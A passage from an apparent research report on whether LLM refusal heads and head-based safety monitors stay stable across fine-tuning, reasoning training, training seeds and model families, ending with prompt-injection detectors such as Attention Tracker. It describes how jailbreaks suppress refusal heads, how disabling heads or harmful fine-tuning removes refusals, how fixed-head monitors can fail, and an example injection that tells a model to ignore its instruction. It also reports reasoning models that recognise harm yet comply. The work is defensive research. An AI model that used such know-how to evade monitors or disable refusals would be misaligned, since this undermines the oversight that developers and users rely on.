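Further training can change which heads matter, and the aim of the training seems to matter more than the amount. Hunyuan-A13B kept most of its top retrieval heads through another 200 billion tokens of text, yet safety training with only 256 harmful requests made four chat models much less dependent on their top refusal heads. Many models are also trained for goals other than safety, such as mathematics, and this can still change how they refuse.

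### Three ways to teach the same refusals

If inherited heads determine how a model refuses, then different kinds of safety training on the same base model should end up relying on much the same heads. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tested this on the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, training each in three ways:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to imitate good answers, including safe answers to harmful requests.
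- **Reasoning-augmented SFT** adds a written chain of reasoning before each answer, which explains why the request is safe or harmful.
- **ORPO**, a form of preference optimization, gives the model a good and a bad answer to each prompt and trains it to prefer the good one.

They then patched activations from harmless prompts into harmful ones, one component at a time, and measured how far each patch moved the model from refusing towards complying. An effect of 1 means the patched model behaved as it does on the harmless prompt. A negative effect means the component had been reducing refusal.

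In Llama, head 25 in a late layer worked against refusal after all three kinds of training, with an effect of −0.33 after SFT, −0.20 after reasoning-augmented SFT and −0.15 after ORPO. The head kept its role, as the inheritance view predicts, but the size of its effect varied by about a factor of two. The other components changed more. After reasoning-augmented SFT, the MLP in layer 31 dominated with an effect of +0.90, while after ORPO the effect was spread across several MLPs.

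Gemma's heads changed more clearly. After SFT and ORPO, all the heads and MLPs that Nguyen and colleagues tested supported refusal to a similar degree, with effects between +0.24 and +0.47. After reasoning-augmented SFT, the heads had almost no effect (−0.09 to +0.08), and most of the support for refusal came from MLPs. The head they ranked strongest was 40-14 after SFT and 40-12 after ORPO. This is weak evidence that the role moved within the layer, because the effects were so similar that the ranking changed when they resampled the prompts, with rank correlations of only 0.45 and 0.39. Qwen's results give little evidence either way, because its MLPs mattered more than its heads after every kind of training.

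The experiment covered only heads in the five layers with the largest effects, which were late in the network, so it would have missed an early head such as 2-26 in Llama-2-7b-chat. Training might therefore leave the heads that detect harm in place and mainly change the components that respond to that detection. The amount of data could also explain some of the difference, because the ORPO models were trained on about 11,000 prompts and the others on 20,000.

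### Training refusal to use more heads

Huang and colleagues, who ranked heads by how much they write along the refusal direction, think attackers can exploit a model whose refusals depend on a small set of heads. They devised a training method, attention head-level dropout (AHD), to make refusal depend on more heads. In each training pass on harmful requests, AHD switches off each head with a probability of 0.5 and doubles the output of the rest, which keeps the expected total the same. A model that relied on heads 12-0 and 12-1 would lose both in a quarter of these passes, so training favours refusals that other heads can also produce.

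Huang and colleagues applied AHD to four models that already had safety training. They trained each model on 256 harmful requests paired with the model's own responses. To preserve its general abilities, they also trained it, without dropout, on a set of ordinary instructions.

They then disabled up to 200 heads in order of their scores, in the models before and after AHD, and counted harmful answers to 50 requests. In all four original models, harmful answers soon became much more common, but after AHD they increased much more gradually. The models trained with AHD also resisted four automated jailbreak attacks far better, without refusing many more harmless requests that look dangerous.

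| Model | Harmful answers under attack, before | Harmful answers under attack, after | Harmless requests refused, before | Harmless requests refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 38–100% | 0–1% | 79% | 81% |
| Llama-3-8B | 74–100% | 0–1% | 63% | 60% |
| Qwen-7B | 81–100% | 0–2% | 54% | 54% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 75–100% | 1–21% | 15% | 13% |

These results compare each new model with the original, so some of the improvement could come from the extra safety training rather than the dropout. A model trained on the same data without dropout would be a better control.

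There are also two possible explanations for why disabling heads did less damage after AHD. Many heads may now contribute to every refusal, or the original heads may still contribute the most, with new backups compensating when those heads are disabled. The second explanation is plausible because training with dropout favors such backups. If it is right, a monitor that reads the original heads would be more likely to keep working. Researchers could test the two explanations by comparing each head's contribution in the intact model before and after AHD.

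### Choosing which heads to train

Developers can also limit safety training to certain heads. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, wanted to avoid the loss of general ability that often comes with safety training. Their method, CAST, gives each head *h* a conflict score before training starts:

$$C(h)=\frac{1-\cos(g_{\text{safe}},g_{\text{util}})}{2}\cdot\exp\big(H_{\text{gen}}-H_{\text{safe}}\big)$$

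The two *g* terms are gradients, the directions in which training on refusals and on general questions would push the head's weights. The fraction is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they point in opposite directions. H_gen ranks the head by how much disabling it changes the model's accuracy on general questions, and H_safe by how much disabling it changes the rate of safe responses. Both are percentile ranks between 0 and 1. A head gets a high score if the two kinds of training would push its weights in different directions and it matters more for general ability than for safety.

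Cai and colleagues sorted the heads into four equal groups by score and trained one group at a time, changing only the query matrices. Each cell below gives two average scores out of 100, first for general ability and then for safety.

| Model | Original | All heads | Random quarter | High-conflict quarter | Low-conflict quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66 / 67 | 37 / 91 | 58 / 94 | 56 / 92 | 61 / 93 |
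| Qwen2.5-7B | 77 / 57 | 50 / 89 | 70 / 79 | 55 / 77 | 73 / 82 |
| Mistral-7B | 35 / 50 | 26 / 73 | 31 / 66 | 19 / 70 | 33 / 65 |

Training the low-conflict heads preserved more general ability than training the high-conflict ones in all three models. The difference was 18 points in Qwen and 13 in Mistral, but only 5 in Llama. In Mistral, though, training the low-conflict quarter improved safety the least.

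The more important result for stability is that safety improved substantially whichever quarter of the heads Cai and colleagues trained, even a random one. Safety training evidently doesn't have to change one particular set of heads. But this doesn't show that the trained heads became safety heads. Changing a head's queries changes what it attends to, and therefore what it passes to later layers, so refusals may still depend on the same later heads as before. The main results are measurements of the models' answers, which can't show which heads the refusals depend on.

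CAST could still interfere with a monitor. Its formula lowers a head's score if disabling that head has a large effect on safety, so existing safety heads are more likely to fall in the low-conflict quarter. A developer who used the method to protect general abilities might then retrain the heads that the monitor reads.

### Training that removes refusals

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which may include harmful requests with compliant answers. In *Surgery*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for a sign of this in attention sinks, which are uninformative tokens, usually the first in a text, that receive a large share of attention. For each head, they measured the average attention from other tokens to the sink, first on harmful requests with harmful answers and then on harmful requests with refusals. They define the head's sink divergence as the first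 average minus the second, so it is positive if the head attends to the sink more when the answer is harmful.

As the harmful share of the fine-tuning data rose from zero to half, the number of heads with positive divergence rose from 553 to 580. This net change is small. It would be less than 3% of the heads in a model with 1,024, and heads with divergence near zero could change sign without much else changing. The figures come from models fine-tuned with Lisa, an existing defence that limits how far a model can move from its original weights, so undefended models might change more.

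Liu and colleagues also disabled heads with positive divergence. They report in a heading and a later summary that this made the model less harmful, but they state the opposite in a sentence in between. Their training experiment is better evidence. When they added a penalty for positive divergence during fine-tuning, the share of harmful answers was on average 5 to 11 percentage points lower than with six other defences. This suggests that sink divergence is related to how models learn harmful behaviour, but it doesn't show that any safety head lost its role.

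A small experiment that one researcher posted online in 2026 shows more about where such a change takes effect. It used a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned with LoRA to give bad medical advice. The researcher ran this model and the original on the same questions and copied the outputs of 17 heads, all in layers 12 to 19, from the original into the fine-tuned model. An AI judge rated 27 of the fine-tuned model's 36 answers safe with these outputs copied in, compared with 3 without them and 30 for the original model.

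If the result is right, the later layers of the fine-tuned model still responded to these heads' old outputs much as they had before. Prakash and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about arithmetic training when they copied head outputs between models. But the 17 heads' outputs may have changed only because earlier layers gave them different inputs, so the experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning altered the heads themselves. The components that fine-tuning had altered most were also not the ones that most influenced the answers.

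The study is also one person's exploratory work, with one training seed per model and few questions. Copying the 17 heads also shifted the model's scores on unrelated science questions, far more than copying random components did, so the effect was not specific to medical advice. A repeat on Llama-3.1-8B was less complete, raising the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original model. Giving bad medical advice is also a different problem from complying with harmful requests, and may involve different heads.

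### Heads that appear during reasoning training

Developers now train many models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) applied EAP-IG, the gradient-based method used to find the Pythia circuits, to identify which heads were active on mathematics problems before and after three kinds of reasoning training. The first, distillation, trains a model on reasoning written by a stronger model. The second, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), here trains it on worked solutions to mathematics problems. In the third, a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

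About two thirds of the heads in the original circuit and all the MLPs were still active after distillation, and many new heads had become active. SFT produced a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Park and colleagues traced the model's circuit every 100 training steps and found that about half of the new heads appeared within the first 100 steps. Most of them stayed active until the end of training.

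The circuit changed less steadily during GRPO, with heads joining and dropping out again as the model's reward rose and fell. The final set of new heads was small and overlapped little with the set from SFT. A list of important heads made partway through a GRPO run could therefore soon be out of date, even if the run adds few heads overall.

The contrast was weaker in Llama-3.2-1B, where GRPO also activated many heads in the later part of training. Park and colleagues suggest that this model started with weaker mathematical skills, so GRPO had to build up more abilities instead of refining existing ones. If so, a developer can't predict from the training method alone how many heads will change.

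Some of this turnover may come from the measurement. For the original model, Park and colleagues gave EAP-IG a normal input containing the opening of the model's own typical answer and an altered input containing the opening of a reasoning model's answer. For the trained model, they swapped the two openings. The two circuits therefore come from slightly different comparisons, and EAP-IG can return different circuits even for an unchanged model. The share of heads that lost their role could be well below one third.

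The evidence that the new heads matter is also mixed. Disabling some of them lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model's score on a 30-question mathematics competition from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one question, but raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score from 40.0% to 53.3%. Disabling about ten of the heads that SFT had added often brought scores close to zero. But disabling heads from a trivia circuit also reduced the smaller distilled model's scores to zero, so models of this size may break easily when heads are disabled.

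The active heads can change even without training. Qwen3-8B had many more active heads on the same kinds of problem when its written-reasoning setting was turned off. Researchers comparing heads before and after reasoning training should therefore keep this setting the same.

### Refusal in reasoning models

These were mathematics heads, but reasoning models can also have heads that make refusal less likely. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* trained a probe to predict refusal from a model's activations and applied it at every token. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted chance of refusal rose during reasoning and levelled off near the value for well-aligned models. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens before the answer.

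To find the heads responsible, *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* fed each head's output at that point to the probe separately. A small number of heads, mostly in deeper layers, strongly lowered the refusal score. Disabling the top 3% of heads cut harmful answers to below 10%. With no heads disabled, two of the distilled models gave harmful answers to 31% and 32% of direct harmful requests. Disabling 10% of heads more than doubled the refusal score, but the researchers didn't generate answers at this setting because disabling so many heads can make the text incoherent.

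Reasoning training may have created these refusal-suppression heads, or the models may have inherited them. Inheritance is plausible because head 25 in Llama-3.1-8B worked against refusal even after ordinary SFT. To find out, researchers would have to test the same heads in each model before its reasoning training. Better-aligned reasoning models such as Phi-4-Reasoning showed little or no sign of the sudden drop, so reasoning training doesn't always lead to it.

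Such heads are a problem for a monitor that predicts whether a model will refuse. If it reads only the heads that promote refusal, or reads them in the middle of the reasoning, it could predict a refusal when the model is about to comply. A monitor that only has to recognize harmful requests would be less affected, since the models seem to recognize the harm and comply anyway.

*When Thinking Backfires* is one of the few papers to examine refusal heads before and after fine-tuning. When reasoning is turned off in Qwen3-4B, head 10-16 is one of the heads that attend to the empty reasoning section. When reasoning is turned on, it attends to the word "assistant" instead, and the model refuses less often. The paper reports that this shift in attention persisted after the model was fine-tuned on reasoning problems, but the model's activations at the same positions separated refusal from compliance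 less well than before.

These heads still attend to the same positions after fine-tuning, but they may now copy different information from them, so attention patterns alone can't establish that the heads are stable. Earlier layers might also have stopped storing useful information at those positions. Disabling the heads again in the fine-tuned model would show whether they still support refusal.

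The loss of safety seems to come from the reasoning itself rather than from training on mathematical text. Fine-tuning eight models on grade-school math problems raised the share of harmful answers by an average of 5 percentage points, and by almost 9 in Qwen3-4B. Training the models only to copy text from the same problems hardly changed the average share. So a developer who fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose can't assume that the model's refusals will be unaffected, even if its safety heads still attend to the same tokens.

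### How much training the old heads survive

Inherited heads are most likely to keep their roles when fine-tuning is brief and has little to do with refusal. Most of the evidence comes from heads with other functions, but it covers many models. Safety training is probably more likely to change the roles of heads that help produce a refusal than of those that detect harm.

When training targets refusal, even the 256 harmful requests that AHD used can reduce a model's dependence on its top heads. AHD is an extreme case because it is designed to spread refusal across heads. After ordinary safety training, it seems more likely that most of the old heads will still matter, but some will matter less while other heads or MLPs contribute more to refusal. Head 25 in Llama-3.1-8B fits this pattern, as do the heads that Pandere and colleagues followed through instruction tuning. After a safety update,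 a developer should therefore check both whether the old heads are still in the top ten and how strongly they affect refusal. These checks don't establish whether an unchanged monitor is still accurate.

The largest gap in the evidence is that none of these studies follows the same safety heads through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, which developers often apply one after another. Nguyen and colleagues trained separate copies of each base model, and Park and colleagues followed mathematics heads through one method at a time.

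As with Hunyuan-A13B's retrieval heads, small losses could add up. If each of three training stages replaced two of a model's ten safety heads at random, and no lost head returned, only about five of the original ten would remain, although each stage would look stable compared with the one before. To measure this, researchers would need to save the model after every stage and compare each version with the first as well as the one before it.

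## Do heads match across training runs, sizes and model families?

After fine-tuning, researchers can check whether head 14-7 still has the same function. A model trained from scratch has no earlier version of the head to compare, and developers regularly replace their models with new ones of a different size or design. Knowledge about safety heads would carry over to these new models only if separately trained models learn the same or similar components and circuits. Researchers call the hypothesis that they do universality.

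The order of heads is arbitrary, which rules out the strongest form of universality, that head 14-7 does the same job in every model with the same design. Experiments can test weaker forms, such as whether every model has some head for a given job, or whether such heads form at about the same depth or stage of training.

### Why an index means nothing in another training run

The order of the heads in a layer is arbitrary because the layer adds up their outputs. A layer with 32 heads has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orderings, all of which compute the same function. Training starts from random weights and doesn't favor any ordering. So if a head in one run has an exact counterpart in the same layer of another run, the two have a 1 in 32 chance of sharing an index. Even if all ten safety heads of a model had exact counterparts in the same layers, the expected number with matching indices would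 be about 0.3.

Finding a head's counterpart in another run would not be enough to transfer a monitor to it. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, point out that a head still copies the same information if its value matrix is multiplied by any invertible matrix and its output matrix by the inverse. But the 128 numbers between the two matrices change, so a probe trained on them in one run would be useless in the other. Rotating the whole residual stream also leaves the model's behavior unchanged if every matrix that reads from it or writes to it rotates too, so a refusal direction from one run has no fixed meaning in another.

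A head in one model may also have no single counterpart in another. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) notes that one head is equivalent to two heads that have the same attention pattern and each supply part of the output. One model might detect violent requests with one head while another uses two, each of which would look half as important.

Li and Shen tried to undo these differences. They matched the heads of separately trained models, adjusted for the other symmetries, and then blended the two sets of weights in varying proportions. With 160-million-parameter language models, the blends predicted text almost as well as the originals, and with billion-parameter models they were only slightly worse. This suggests that separate runs reach more similar solutions than their raw weights indicate. But Li and Shen tuned the alignment to keep the blends accurate, and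 average accuracy on ordinary text is weak evidence of whether a few refusal heads line up.

### How well heads match between seeds

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested whether separate training runs of the same design on the same data produce the same attention heads. They trained small GPT-style models in 26 configurations. Twenty-four of these covered every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, MLPs or no MLPs, and one of two optimizers (the algorithms that update the weights). They trained 50 copies of each from different seeds, on 2 billion tokens. The other two configurations were versions of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, and they trained five copies of each on 9 billion tokens.

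They compared heads by their attention weights, because every copy reads the same tokens in the same order. The stability of head *i* in copy *m* is:

$$S_i^{(m)}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\;\max_{j}\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\big(A_i^{m}(p),A_j^{n}(p)\big)$$

Here *A*(*p*) is a head's full table of attention weights on prompt *p*. The cosine is 1 if two tables are identical and 0 if the two heads never attend to the same tokens. For each of the other *N* − 1 copies, the formula averages the cosine over 100 prompts for each head *j* in the same layer and keeps the highest average. It then averages these best matches over the copies. The order of the heads within a layer has no effect, since any of them can be the best match.

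In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. The last layers were more stable than the middle ones. Bali and colleagues also let heads match across layers, but this raised scores only slightly. Most best matches were at the same depth, though heads in the middle of the network often matched heads in neighbouring layers.

The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was generally 40% to 80% of the way through the network. In later layers, unstable heads tended to matter more for the model's predictions than stable heads in the same layer, though the correlations were small and noisy. If that holds in larger models, the heads most worth monitoring could be the hardest to find again in another model.

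Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 words, but part of this fall is a mathematical effect of prompt length. In a short prompt, heads have few earlier tokens to choose from, so their tables can't differ much. For example, if one head attends only to the first token and an unrelated head spreads its attention evenly, their cosine is 0.68 on a prompt of 5 tokens and 0.30 on a prompt of 50. A monitor may have to process thousands of tokens, far more than this test covered.

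The near-perfect score in the first layer also calls for caution. Bali and colleagues found that heads in early and late layers resemble their neighbours, while heads in the middle are more distinctive. If all the heads in a layer attend to similar tokens, almost any of them will closely match a head in another copy, whether or not it has a definite role. The score also doesn't measure what a head copies, so two heads could match perfectly and still pass on different information.

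Heads in the 8- and 12-layer models were also clearly more stable when trained with AdamW, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step (weight decay), than with plain Adam. The switch barely changed how well the models predicted text. The gains in stability were small in 2- and 4-layer models with MLPs. Weight decay may help by limiting the size of the query matrices. Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable in all 18 configurations with at least four layers, although the correlation ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. Developers already use weight decay for most large models, so the results with plain Adam probably overstate how much the heads of those models vary.

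The residual stream was consistently more stable than the heads that write to it. This fits the view that functions persist while the heads that perform them change, which earlier evidence supported within single training runs. But Bali and colleagues measured the residual stream with a different score, centered kernel alignment, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret. That score reflects which inputs a model represents as similar, and rotating the residual stream doesn't change it, so two residual streams could get a perfect score even if their refusal directions differ.

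GPT-2 small, the largest model in the study, has 124 million parameters, less than a fiftieth as many as Llama-2-7b. None of the models had safety training, so the study can't show how refusal heads vary between seeds.

### Regular timing, irregular position

Before counting matches, researchers have to decide what would make two heads "the same". Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five axes of correspondence:

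- **Functional:** some component in each model does the job.
- **Developmental:** the components appear at a similar point in training.
- **Positional:** they are in the same layer, or at the same fraction of the network's depth.
- **Relational:** they interact with other components in the same way, as when an induction head relies on a head that attends to the previous token.
- **Configurational:** they correspond to similar regions or structures in the space of weights or activations.

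Trott treats only the functional axis as strictly necessary. The other axes are still useful, because a head that reliably forms in the last few layers is much easier to find than one that could form in any layer.

To test the developmental and positional axes, Trott looked for previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, in four Pythia models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds of each. Each head's score was the average share of its attention that went to the previous token in English stories.

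Strong previous-token heads consistently appeared at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all runs of all sizes explained 95% of the variation in the top head's score. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more abruptly, and their top heads scored higher.

The heads' position was less regular. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across the four sizes, the strongest heads tended only weakly to form near the middle layers. A monitor that reads only layer 3 would miss a head that formed in layer 4.

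Trott measured attention without checking what the heads contribute to the model's predictions. Only 4 of the 16 checkpoints came after step 1,000, so Trott could have missed a later switch from one head to another, like the one in Pythia-1b. Still, attending to the previous token is one of the simplest things a head can do. If even that function moves between layers when only the seed changes, there is little reason to expect refusal heads to stay in the same layers.

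Heads that do the same job in models of different sizes can also differ in how generally they do it. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for heads that attend from an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, such as from "lamb" to "marinated". Pythia-14M had two strong candidates, both in layer 3, while Pythia-410M had more, spread over several layers. When they put extra words between the ambiguous word and the clue, or used a verb as the clue, the smaller model's heads often stopped attending to the clue, but several of the larger model's heads still did. A refusal head in a small model might similarly respond only to obvious wording, which would make it a poor guide to its counterpart in a larger model.

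### Detecting harm and producing refusals in different families

Whole attention layers and MLPs match across model families better than individual heads do. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) examined 18 base models and their instruction-tuned versions from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. In all 36 models, probes on attention-layer outputs did better on average than probes on MLP outputs, and the difference was largest in the early layers.

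They then measured which components produce the refusal. At each point in the network, they converted the residual stream into scores for possible next tokens and compared the scores of words typical of refusing with those of words typical of complying. In all 18 tuned models, the MLPs shifted the scores towards refusal on harmful prompts more than the attention layers did. The last quarter of the network supplied a median of 64% of the MLPs' contribution in the tuned models, compared with 23% in the base models.

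The two stages also seem linked. When Weng and colleagues altered the output of earlier attention layers, the refusal signal changed, and restoring the later MLPs' original outputs removed much of that change. This agrees with the weight swap in Llama-2-7b-chat, where the tuned MLPs kept the model refusing even with the base model's attention weights.

The measurements could exaggerate the division. Converting the residual stream into token scores works best near the end of a network, so late components may look more important than they are. A probe on early attention may also succeed by detecting alarming words rather than harmful intent. But both problems should affect all three families similarly, and neither would explain why the late MLPs contribute so much more after tuning.

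Individual heads are much less consistent. In Llama and Qwen, the heads that write most strongly along the refusal direction are late in the network. The Gemma model that *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* examined has no equivalent late heads, and its top heads are spread from 12% to 60% of the way through the network.

### Heads that jailbreaks suppress and heads that stay active

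A jailbreak doesn't affect all safety heads in the same way. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (ICML 2026), Yin, Han and Li compared harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and the same harmful requests inside a successful jailbreak. They scored each head by how much it contributed to the refusal direction and kept the heads that responded differently to harmful and harmless requests.

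Some of those heads contributed much less when the jailbreak worked ("suppressed" in the table below). Others contributed even more than they did on the plain harmful request ("persistently active"). A third group, larger than either of these in all three models, barely changed.

| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of refused requests and successful jailbreaks | 378 | 176 | 40 |
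| Heads examined | 480 | 416 | 1,728 |
| Suppressed heads | 20 | 21 | 62 |
| Persistently active heads | 19 | 17 | 83 |
| Main layers of the suppressed heads | 0–3 | 0–3 | 0–6 |
| Main layers of the persistently active heads | 5–12 | 5–12 | 8–20 |

Meta pretrained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B separately, so neither model could have inherited its heads from the other. In both, most of the suppressed heads are in earlier layers than most of the persistently active ones. When Yin and colleagues weakened the suppressed heads, both models complied with most harmful requests, while weakening random heads had a much smaller effect. Weakening the persistently active heads under a jailbreak reduced refusal-related activity in later layers by 14% to 18%, so other components must also help sustain it.

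The order of the two groups is a more convincing result than the similar number of heads in the two smaller models, because the number depends on how different a head's responses must be before it counts. With a slightly stricter cut-off, Llama-3-8B has 7 suppressed heads and 8 persistently active ones, and with a slightly looser one it has 45 and 51.

The analysis of Llama-3-70B is preliminary because only 40 of roughly 10,000 jailbreak attempts gave a usable pair. The same order appeared, but the role was spread over more heads. Yin and colleagues had to weaken about five times as many suppressed heads as in Llama-3-8B to get a comparable effect. The larger model has about four times as many heads in the layers they examined, so the share of heads involved is similar. Tigges and colleagues likewise found larger circuits in larger Pythia models.

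Neither the layer numbers nor the relative depths of the persistently active heads match well between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B. The heads lie roughly 16% to 38% of the way through the smaller model and 10% to 25% of the way through the larger one. These ranges are incomplete because Yin and colleagues examined only the layers up to the one where they had measured the refusal direction, which was layer 12 in Llama-3-8B and layer 26 in Llama-3-70B.

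Even the order may depend on how researchers score heads. Huang and colleagues found that one jailbreak almost silenced head 12-1 of Llama-2-7b-chat, but Yin and colleagues found mostly persistently active heads in that layer. Yin and colleagues traced the refusal direction back through earlier layers, unlike Huang and colleagues, and the two teams used different sets of attacks.

Evidence from outside the Llama family is less direct. Yin and colleagues also built a detector of harmful requests and tested it on seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Its average F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.75 to 0.89. The same method therefore found a usable signal in all three families, but the researchers had to choose the components and settings separately for each model. The number of components that the detector averaged ranged from 38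 to 875, and the alarm threshold from 0.7 to 5.0.

### Injection-sensitive heads in current models

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) used the same test on a Qwen model and a Gemma model to find heads whose attention moves away from the trusted instruction during an injection. The test selected 19 heads in Qwen and 12 in Gemma.

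Even layer numbers are hard to compare between these two models. Qwen has full attention only at every fourth layer (3, 7 and so on up to 39), while Gemma has 30 attention layers. Counting only the full-attention layers would give Qwen's heads different layer numbers than counting every layer. Many of Gemma's heads also can't have a counterpart at the same depth in Qwen.

### How much universality survives

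The best-supported form of universality is that different models develop components with similar functions. Separately trained models reliably develop previous-token heads, and models from three families contain components that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Reasonable evidence also supports a common order, in which attention picks up signs of harm early and MLPs produce most of the refusal late. A head's position in one model is at best a rough guide to where a similar head will be in another, and its index doesn't help. Someone who knows a model's safety heads therefore knows what kind of head to look for in its successor, but has to run the search again.

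Both Bali et al. and Trott changed little except the seed within each design, but they used small models without safety training. The studies of refusal used much larger models, but those models also differed in training data, size, architecture and safety training, any of which could explain why the heads were in different places. None of these studies gave the same safety training to copies of a model pretrained from different seeds and then compared their safety heads. Such a study could start with the nine Pythia-410M seeds, which would need little compute, though a model that small may learn only a crude form of refusal.

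Even a basic comparison of heads across training runs is missing at frontier scale. Llama-3-70B, which Meta released in 2024, is the largest model in this report with a head-by-head analysis of refusal, and that analysis relies on 40 pairs of prompts. Outside researchers can't inspect the heads of closed models, and training a second copy of a frontier model with a different seed would be extremely expensive. A developer could more easily run the same search on successive models, but that would not separate the effect of the seed from the effects of other changes between them.

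Researchers also cannot safely extrapolate from small models, because the trends conflict. Bali and colleagues found that heads match less well in deeper models, and frontier models are much deeper than 12 layers. However, Trott found that previous-token heads form at more similar points in training across larger models, and larger Pythia models tend to keep more of their circuits as training continues.

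## Do prompt-injection detectors built on chosen heads carry over?

A monitor that reads a fixed list of heads may work well on the model and prompts its developers tested but fail on others. The most direct evidence comes from prompt-injection detectors. In a typical attack, a user asks a model to summarize an email that contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's other messages to a stranger, and the attack succeeds if the model follows that instruction.

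Such a detector can carry over in three ways:

- **New text:** the same heads, in the same model, still detect attacks in kinds of text that played no part in choosing them.
- **New model:** the same procedure for choosing heads finds useful ones in a different model.
- **Updated model:** the same heads still detect attacks after a developer has fine-tuned, compressed or otherwise changed the model.

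Researchers have tested detectors on new text and new models, with mixed results. There is much less evidence about updated models, the case a developer with a working monitor is most likely to face.

### How Attention Tracker chooses and reads its heads

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, noticed that just before a model starts its answer, certain heads attend mainly to the instruction it is supposed to follow. When the data contains an injected instruction, those heads attend to that instead. Their detector measures the shift with a focus score for each head:

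$$\text{focus}=\frac{A(\text{instruction})}{A(\text{instruction})+A(\text{data})}$$

Here *A* is the total attention the head pays from the last token of the prompt to each part. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, point out that the detector's public code uses this ratio, but the formula in the original paper counts only attention to the instruction.

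Suppose a head gives 0.30 of its attention to the instruction, 0.10 to the data and 0.60 to the first token and formatting marks. Its focus score is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. If an injection changes the instruction's share to 0.10 and the data's to 0.30, the score falls to 0.25.

To choose the heads, Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 ordinary sentences, which served as the data for an instruction to say a random word. They made an attacked copy of each sentence by adding a plain order to ignore that instruction. For each head, they calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its score on the normal and attacked prompts, and kept the head if:

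$$(\mu_{\text{normal}}-4\sigma_{\text{normal}})-(\mu_{\text{attack}}+4\sigma_{\text{attack}})>0$$

A head passes if its mean focus on normal prompts minus four standard deviations is higher than its mean focus on attacked prompts plus four standard deviations. A head with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.05 on normal prompts, and 0.30 and 0.04 on attacked ones, passes because 0.60 − 0.46 = 0.14. A head whose mean falls from 0.70 to 0.35, with standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.06, fails because 0.38 − 0.59 = −0.21. The second head's focus drops a lot, but it varies too much across prompts to pass.

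The detector then takes the unweighted average of the chosen heads' focus scores and flags a prompt if the average is below a threshold. If three heads score 0.30, 0.25 and 0.35, the average is 0.30, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the prompt.

In Llama-3-8B, the rule kept about 0.3% of the heads (three of 1,024), and the AUROC was 0.986 on one public set of injections. A stricter rule that kept about one head lowered the AUROC to 0.869, and averaging all the heads lowered it to 0.821. With three heads, a change in any one would affect a third of the score.

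Engineers can already run Attention Tracker on a live model with an add-on that *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes for vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. The add-on uses whichever heads the operator has listed in its settings. If the operator replaces the model but keeps the list, the add-on may keep producing scores from heads that do something else in the new model.

### The same heads on new text

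Hung and colleagues reported that heads chosen on the synthetic sentences also work on other datasets. Across five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.99 or 1.00 on one public benchmark and 0.97 to 0.99 on another, deepset. They also measured each head's drop in attention in a Qwen2 model on three datasets, and the heads with the largest drops were consistent across the three.

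This was a fairly easy test. Both benchmarks consist of single requests, not multi-step tasks. The deepset prompts also come without an instruction, so Hung and colleagues added one in the same form they had used to choose the heads. When they tried 14 instructions with the Qwen2 model, the AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.98.

In October 2026, Kawasaki and Lee repeated the test on the same five models and added three benchmarks that are closer to how people use AI agents. In AgentDojo, an agent carries out tasks such as banking, and the injection is inside long, structured tool output. InjecAgent also has injections in tool output, and LLMail-Inject has them in emails to an AI assistant. The table gives Attention Tracker's AUROC with heads chosen on synthetic sentences.

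| Model | deepset | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
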